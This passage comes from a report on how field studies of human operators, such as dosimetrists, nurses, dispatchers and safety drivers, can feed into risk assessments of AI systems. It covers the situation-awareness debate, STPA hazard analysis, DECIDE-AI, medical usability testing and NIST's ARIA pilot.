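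The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces and argue that an interviewer who wants people to remember will do the interview properly. Neither rules out a change of tone just before the student turns the card over. A second interviewer who didn't know about the swap would have been a better safeguard. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent, although this hardly affects the result.

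The guided students also spent between 17 and 45 minutes thinking about a face before they saw the wrong one. Students who spent as long describing the face without any special method might have done equally well, but the study had no such group. And noticing the swap proves only that a student remembered which face they had chosen, not that they really had zoomed in on the mouth or that doing so determined their choice.

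Still, the experiment is good evidence that the way an interviewer asks affects how much people can accurately recall. It also gives an idea of how much time this kind of interview takes. The students had made those choices in about three seconds on average, so a full account of a radiologist's day, with more than 100 mammograms, would take too long. An investigator could spend the time on one missed alert.

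### Experience, cause and performance

The experiments described above test different kinds of statement, and an operator can make all of them in one sentence. An operator who says "I was rushed, so I missed the alert, but I usually catch them" is describing an experience, explaining a mistake and estimating their usual performance.

| Kind of report | Example | How a researcher could check it |
|---|---|---|
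| What it was like | "I felt rushed" | Only indirectly, for example against behaviour at the time |
| Why it happened | "I missed the alert because I was rushed" | Vary the time pressure and compare the misses |
| How well it went | "I usually catch them" | Count the alerts caught and missed |

Nisbett and Wilson's findings mainly cast doubt on people's explanations, and METR's trial casts doubt on their estimates of performance. Neither gives much reason to doubt that the METR developers felt faster. People can also misdescribe an experience, as Petitmengin and colleagues accept, but usually no one else is better placed to describe it.

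The oncologist who spoke of rusting intuition was reporting a feeling and implying both a cause and a loss of skill. The Polish endoscopy study measured something close to loss of skill but included no questions about how the doctors felt. Drone crews who report nightmares are describing their experience. If they rank shift work above killing as a source of stress, they are also explaining that experience, and the explanation deserves more caution.

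A mistaken belief can still be useful evidence, because people act on what they believe. Developers who overestimate how much time AI saves them will use it on tasks where it wastes time. If nurses think an alarm is never right, their hospital has a safety problem even when the alarm is accurate.

### Are complacency and situation awareness folk models?

Some human-factors researchers doubt whether their field should describe inner states at all. *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argues that several of the field's favourite concepts are folk models, which sound scientific but explain little. Its main example is complacency.

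There are three objections to concepts such as complacency. The first is that they replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things a researcher can measure. Saying that a pilot missed a warning out of complacency may add nothing to saying that the pilot missed it. The second is that no observation could prove such a concept wrong, and the third is that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform.

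In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) repeats a parody of circular reasoning in which an operator loses situation awareness because of complacency, and the only proof of complacency is that loss. Researchers who study AI could make the same mistake. If their only evidence that dispatchers distrust a model is that the dispatchers ignore its alerts, distrust can't explain why they ignore them.

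Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts in their title. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, an air traffic controller may know that two aircraft are converging and still give the wrong instruction, or may not know and avoid a collision by luck. Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that researchers can use the concepts to make predictions that could prove wrong, and to help predict how well people and machines will work together.

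The charge of circularity applies to an accident investigator who writes that a crew "lost situation awareness", because the investigator usually has no separate measure of awareness and infers the loss from the crash. It does not apply to a properly run experiment. In SAGAT, for example, the researcher scores pilots' answers about the situation before anyone knows how the simulated flight will end, so the score can turn out to be unrelated to the result.

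*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) covers 243 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference, such as one between two displays, in 94 per cent of the studies that used it as intended. Endsley also reported fairly strong correlations between awareness and performance.

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to how Endsley had calculated those correlations. Endsley had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so, which left out about half of the 241 results in the 38 papers that Bakdash's team could reanalyse. The average correlation was 0.46 with this filter and 0.29 with all the results included. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in performance associated with awareness,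 which falls from about 21 per cent to 8 per cent.

Endsley had also given a paper the top score for prediction if any one of its results was significant. Bakdash and colleagues show that this is too generous, because a paper that reports more results is more likely to have a significant one. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, which was typical, one result has a 41 per cent chance of being significant. If a paper reports three independent results, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 per cent.

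The lower figure still supports a modest version of the reply to Dekker and Hollnagel. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, also finds a moderate link between situation awareness and performance. So awareness seems to help people perform, but many other things matter too, and a manager would be unwise to judge an operator by a single score.

A third view is that awareness belongs to the whole system. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. This is close to Hutchins's account of a ship's crew, in which the log and the chart held part of the team's memory. Endsley objects that a display isn't aware of anything. Much of this disagreement is about words, but it affects where an investigator looks first. If nobody in the control room knew that a valve was open, one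 investigator will ask why the operator didn't know, and another will ask why nothing in the room showed it.

### Who is entitled to know?

Dekker's main objection in 2015 was ethical. He describes a criminal trial in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. A coroner used similar words about the crew of an American jet that bombed three British soldiers in Afghanistan in 2007. With hindsight, anyone can find something an operator didn't know. Dekker fears that researchers who set out to defend operators from unfair blame have given prosecutors a new way to blame them.

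Abandoning the concept of situation awareness wouldn't stop courts from punishing inattention, which they did long before the concept existed. But researchers could refuse to let anyone use their measures as a test of guilt, and Dekker wants the concept's proponents to help defend operators accused of losing situation awareness.

Confidentiality is hard to guarantee in small workplaces. The hospital system that used RadPlan had only seven dosimetrists, so even with names removed, a colleague might recognise one from a job title and a turn of phrase. Researchers can let participants check quotations, combine several people's accounts or leave out a revealing detail, but each of these makes the evidence harder for others to check. They should also tell participants before the first interview that a court may be able to demand the researchers' notes.

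Managers can use a report against staff without going to court. Adam Caplinger, the Uber test driver, lost his job after reporting himself. An operator who has seen this happen to a colleague will probably keep quiet. Some employers also give staff a reason to exaggerate how much AI helps them. According to the review of AI-assisted programming, Shopify expects all its staff to use AI and makes teams show that AI can't do a job before they ask for more people. A developer there who says that AI makes her twice as fast may please her manager, but she may later lose a colleague as a result.

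American aviation's partial answer is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots and controllers can use it to report their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The system protects people who volunteer information, but it doesn't settle what an employer may demand.

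SAGAT only works where somebody can stop the task. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two kinds of brain measurement as a substitute, using datasets of 24 and 29 people. If such measurements became reliable, an employer could monitor operators throughout a shift. Once the shift had begun, operators could not decline to be measured the way they can decline to answer an interview question.

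Employers can argue for monitoring operators' mental states on the grounds that they already test some drivers and pilots for alcohol, and that passengers have a strong interest in whether the person at the controls is awake. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, so a camera that detects a drowsy driver is easier to justify than software that estimates whether a radiologist feels bored. Boredom can also affect safety, however, so people may disagree about whether the safety exception covers such software.

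This kind of monitoring could also make operators less honest. Some American drone operators may already hide symptoms from military doctors for fear of losing their flying duties. An employer that insists on knowing everyone's state of mind may get worse information than one that lets people speak in confidence.

For most purposes, an employer doesn't need to know what any particular person thinks or feels. If half the night shift can't say which pump is running when the simulation is paused, the employer should examine the display and the length of the shift, neither of which requires names. The case for identifying someone is much stronger when the danger is immediate, as with a driver who is falling asleep, but even then the employer needs to know only that he is unfit to drive, not why.

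## What the cases share, and how field findings can enter a risk assessment

In most of these workplaces, the technical measure and the study of the operators recorded different things.

| Case | Technical measure | Study of operators | Separate measurement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch, Copenhagen | 85% of arrests flagged | Possible distrust of alerts | Trial found no clear benefit | Nothing reported |
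| Air traffic control strips | None | Handling strips aids attention | Experiment found no harm without strips | Prototype left sorting to controllers |
| Eye screening, Thailand | 96.8% sensitivity | Long journeys after rejected photographs | Partly, in referral figures | Specialists reviewed rejected images first |
| Sepsis alerts, Duke | 99.34% availability | Nurses' tact with doctors | None | Nothing reported |
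| Radiology, Urbanside | Scores from 0.79 to 0.989 | Know-how missing from reference answers | None | Three of five tools went forward |
| Child protection, Allegheny | 17.9-point racial gap from scores alone | Workers discounted old records | 7.1-point gap in real decisions | Nothing traced to the study |
| Radiation planning | Planning 15% faster | Fewer drafts, "rusting" intuition | No baseline for skill | Display of colleagues' decisions |
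| Tutors, Saarland | 2,493 interactions logged | Boredom, feedback without effect | Questionnaires only | New interface |
| Coding agents | Code passed its tests | Skimmed reviews | None | Nothing reported |
| Uber test cars | 84,000 miles a week | Lapses when working alone | In-car video | Second operator back after the crash |
| Patriot | Probably few errors per aircraft seen | Crews taught to trust the system | Two of eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft | Extra checks, little more training |
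| Lavender, Gaza | About 90% correct | Approval in about 20 seconds | None, and the army disputes it | Nothing known |

Much of what the researchers found was useful work that nobody had recorded, such as how the Duke nurses timed their calls. A manager can eliminate such work without realising it exists.

Operators also changed how they checked the machine, usually by checking less. Dosimetrists drafted fewer alternative plans and developers skimmed an agent's changes, although Allegheny's screeners still compensated for many wrong scores. The nearest person often took the blame, as when Chinese safety drivers received penalty points for the software's traffic offences. Some effects took months to appear, such as the slower manual planning that dosimetrists reported, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed them.

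The cases differ most in how much access researchers had and how much they could prove, and close access didn't guarantee strong evidence. Elish worked closely with Duke's team but could not show that the nurses' tact changed what doctors did. The firmest evidence came from records that organisations already kept, such as Allegheny's screening decisions and the video from Uber's cars, which fieldwork helped to explain. An assessor who needs proof should find out what an organisation already records before sending anyone to observe.

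### Operators as controllers in STPA

The Lancaster engineers found it hard to turn field notes into requirements. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), is one way to do it. STPA starts with how a system is controlled and looks for ways an accident could happen even if every component works, whereas many older kinds of hazard analysis start with a component that breaks.

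1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what, with which commands and what feedback.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how somebody could come to do this.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Every controller has a process model, which for a person means their beliefs about the state of what they control. Feedback keeps these beliefs up to date. If the feedback is late, missing or wrong, a competent operator can give a dangerous command for sensible reasons. STPA therefore gives an operator's beliefs a definite place in an engineering diagram.

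The dosimetrist who drafted fewer plans after seeing RadPlan's can serve as an example.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Field finding | She used to draft three or four plans and now often stops at one or two |
| Hazard (H-1) | A healthy organ receives more radiation than necessary |
| Unsafe control action | The dosimetrist does not revise RadPlan's plan when a better plan would spare a healthy organ [H-1] |
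| Scenario | With few alternatives to compare, she believes the plan is as good as any |
| Requirement | In a random fifth of cases, the dosimetrist drafts a plan before seeing RadPlan's |
| Indicator | The share of deliberately weak plans that dosimetrists catch in a regular exercise |

An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. According to the handbook, the context must be the true state of affairs, not what the controller believes. The dosimetrist's belief therefore belongs in the scenario, where the analyst can consider it alongside other causes of the same omission, such as a full waiting list. An engineer could have written this unsafe control action without visiting the hospital, but the scenario depended on someone having watched a dosimetrist stop drafting.

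The requirement covers only a fifth of cases because an extra draft for every patient might use up the time that RadPlan saves. According to the handbook, an indicator should also come with the assumption behind it, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it fails. Here the assumption is that dosimetrists can still recognise a weak plan. Suppose that every three months, and after each software update, they review 20 old cases on a training copy in which a physicist has planted faults. If they catch 15 or fewer of the faults, the hospital increases manual planning and looks for the cause.

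A team that normally catches 90 per cent of the faults would score 15 or lower by chance in about 4 per cent of exercises, or roughly once in six years of quarterly tests. If its true rate had fallen to 70 per cent, a single exercise would reveal the drop about 76 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the faults are equally hard to spot, but they show that a remark about drafting habits can be turned into a test threshold.

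*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends this kind of seeded error, along with review times and override rates, as a sign of whether human oversight is real. Unlike an approval rate, seeded errors can show whether a reviewer has stopped checking. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't test the indicators. People may also check more carefully in an exercise than on a normal day, but hiding faults among real patients' plans would be dangerous.

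The handbook's example of unchecked assumptions is the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The safety arrangements rested on the assumptions that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that the airline trained its pilots to obey their collision warning system if it contradicted a controller. For some time, only one controller had been on duty at night, and the airline had not been giving that training. Someone who spent a few nights in the control centre could have noticed that the second controller was missing.

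STPA is a worst-case method, so it lists dangers without estimating how likely each one is. Its results also depend on how well the analysts know the work. For example, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used STPA and a related method in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* to study a robot that would hold up patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. They mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions or a misreading of the robot's state rather than broken parts. But the robot is a prototype, so the map describes work as imagined, and the team will have to check it once radiographers use the robot with patients.

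Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that oversight must always match a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model becomes too capable or autonomous for its safeguards, the organisation has to strengthen them or restrict the model. An assessor could apply the same rule when the model has not changed but its overseers have lost skill.

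### Clinical trials and medical devices

Medicine has two established routes for evidence about operators. One is DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first small trials of AI decision support with real patients. These trials come after tests on stored data and before large trials of whether patients benefit. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published the guideline in 2022 after consulting about 150 experts. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

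Researchers who follow it report how much staff used the system, whether they used it as intended and how it changed the workflow. They also report how often users disagreed with the AI and why, what errors occurred, how usable the system was and how users' performance changed as they learned. The Copenhagen trial came out a year earlier. If its researchers had followed these items, they would have had to report what they knew about why dispatchers departed from the alerts.

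DECIDE-AI lists what researchers should report, but it does not set a pass mark or require anyone to run a trial. A team can satisfy much of it with a short questionnaire. Early trials are usually too brief to detect a loss of skill.

Usability engineering has more force because regulators rely on it when they assess medical devices. The main international standard, IEC 62366-1, was published in 2015 and amended in 2020. A manufacturer first describes the intended users, their tasks and where they will work. It then identifies mistakes that could cause harm, tests early versions with users and improves the design. Finally, it tests whether people can use the finished device safely.

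In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group for this last test. Participants carry out the critical tasks under realistic conditions, and testers then ask them about any mistakes and near misses. Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. For a mistake that one user in a hundred would make, the chance is only 14 per cent.

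A usability test could have shown whether Thai nurses understood a message that a photograph was too dark. It might also have revealed the long queues, depending on how the manufacturer had described the place of use. If that description included dim rooms and slow internet, the test should have included them too. Fieldwork before the test can supply such details. A session of an hour or two would still show little about how a nurse will use the device after 1,000 patients.

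### NIST's field tests

NIST's ARIA programme comes closest to adding people to a general AI evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. NIST ran model tests with fixed prompts, had red teams try to make applications break their rules, and had field testers use them for ordinary purposes such as planning a trip. Field testers then rated the application's accuracy and how far they trusted it, and trained annotators assessed the conversations.

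The example results in NIST (2025) run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The applications had different tasks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Application | Model test | Red team | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that avoids spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and the TV guide looked riskier in the field test than in the model test, but the meal planner looked safer, so a field test can raise or lower the assessed risk. The model test of the meal planner had only eight prompts, some deliberately awkward, so its high score may reflect the choice of prompts. The field score is an average of the annotators' and the users' assessments, which also differed. For the TV guide, users' answers produced a risk score of 5.00 and the annotators' labels 3.58. For the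 meal planner, users' answers produced the lower score, 2.03 against 3.56, though a satisfied user may have missed an unsuitable ingredient.

ARIA's field testers used a chatbot in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions" and rated it after a single session. They were not operators, and had no supervisor, queue or job at stake. In its design document, NIST raises the possibility of extending the programme to effects on the workforce if resources allow. NIST (2026) still listed ARIA among its research in March 2026, but the programme's web page has material only from the pilot.

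NIST's newer programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026. It tests models on sealed data that developers cannot have used in training, starting with image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. There are good reasons for this return to technical testing.

### The case for technical measures

A technical measure lets an organisation set limits in advance on what it will accept. A hospital can refuse any AI that misses more than a tenth of tumours, but it can't set a similar limit on how tactfully nurses must pass on a score. Technical measures also let organisations compare products. Researchers in London tested eight eye-screening systems and found that their false-alarm rates varied widely, which a nurse who had used only one of them could not have known.

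Developers can repeat the same test overnight for every new version, whereas the RadPlan study took a year. A test can also reveal errors that no operator would notice. Suppose an update raises a model's miss rate from 10 to 12 per cent. On a test set with 5,000 true cases, misses would rise from about 500 to 600, far more than chance would explain. An operator who handles 100 true cases a year would face about two extra misses and might never learn of either. Similarly, child protection workers could not see a racial gap across thousands of families.

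These advantages are greatest before release, when assessors have stored cases with known answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes how hard measurement becomes after release. The right answers may arrive late or never, and the data may gradually change. An operator's complaint may then be the first sign that something is wrong.

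Rao and colleagues found that human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, and suggested that this kind of monitoring may be "relatively underexplored". People at workshops raise what troubles them, so the difference may indicate where research is missing, but it doesn't measure risk.

### Objections to fieldwork

Small samples are the most obvious weakness. A study of eight tutors or seven dosimetrists can show that a problem exists, but somebody has to count cases to learn how common it is. Sometimes showing that a problem exists is enough. One clinic with a queue since six in the morning disproves the assumption that every clinic can upload photographs quickly. As in a usability test, a small group will probably reveal a common habit and miss a rare one.

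Incident reports offer larger samples. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, started with 1,256 incidents in a public database. They used a language model to pick out those that happened at work, and matched 214 of them to tasks for which workers had rated the traits they wanted in an AI. In 179 of these (84 per cent), the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want, and the language model classified the incident as one that would not have happened without that trait.

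This is a reason to ask workers what they need before building a system, but the percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. The most common mismatch was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Hardly anyone wants an imprecise AI, so many of these cases may just be ordinary inaccuracy. The database also omits the days when an unwanted trait did no harm. The study therefore doesn't show that fieldwork would have prevented five incidents in six.

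Fieldwork is also slow and expensive. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that months could pass before an organisation approved a study, even one exempt from the rules on research with people. But the observation itself can be brief. Researchers spent only about 60 hours observing the brain-scan system in Denmark. Once observers know what to count, software can log some of it cheaply, including review times and overrides. A full field study is easier to justify for a system that plans radiation doses than for one that suggests recipes.

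Two observers may see different things in the same room, which is another objection to fieldwork, but technical assessments also depend on who carries them out. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how a failure could come about) for the same system. Siddique does not test this claim, but the radiology managers at Urbanside met a similar problem when experts disagreed about the right answers.

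Researchers can at least measure some of the disagreement. Two members of De Miguel Velázquez's team independently decided which of 100 incidents had happened at work. Their agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Ethnographers can also have two people label the same notes, although neither can label what the observer didn't write down. Sending two observers on different days would be a better check, but it would cost more.

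The hardest objection to answer is that results may arrive after the model has been replaced. METR's measurement of how much AI slowed developers down was out of date within about a year, and Chinese safety drivers had to relearn how their cars behaved after software updates. Findings about the job last longer than findings about a particular model's mistakes, because a new model doesn't bring a Thai patient closer to a specialist or make an uneventful road easier to watch. Bainbridge's account of monitoring still applied 35 years later, when Elaine Herzberg died.

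The incident study suggests the same division. Incidents involving AI that was too fast and explained too little became less common over the years, while those involving AI that was too imaginative increased after 2022, as generative AI spread. The share of incidents involving unwanted traits stayed high. An organisation can recheck its assumptions at every major update, as the STPA handbook recommends for any change that could undermine them. After an update to RadPlan, the hospital could spend a few days repeating the exercise with 20 faulty plans, and send an observer back only if the result had changed.
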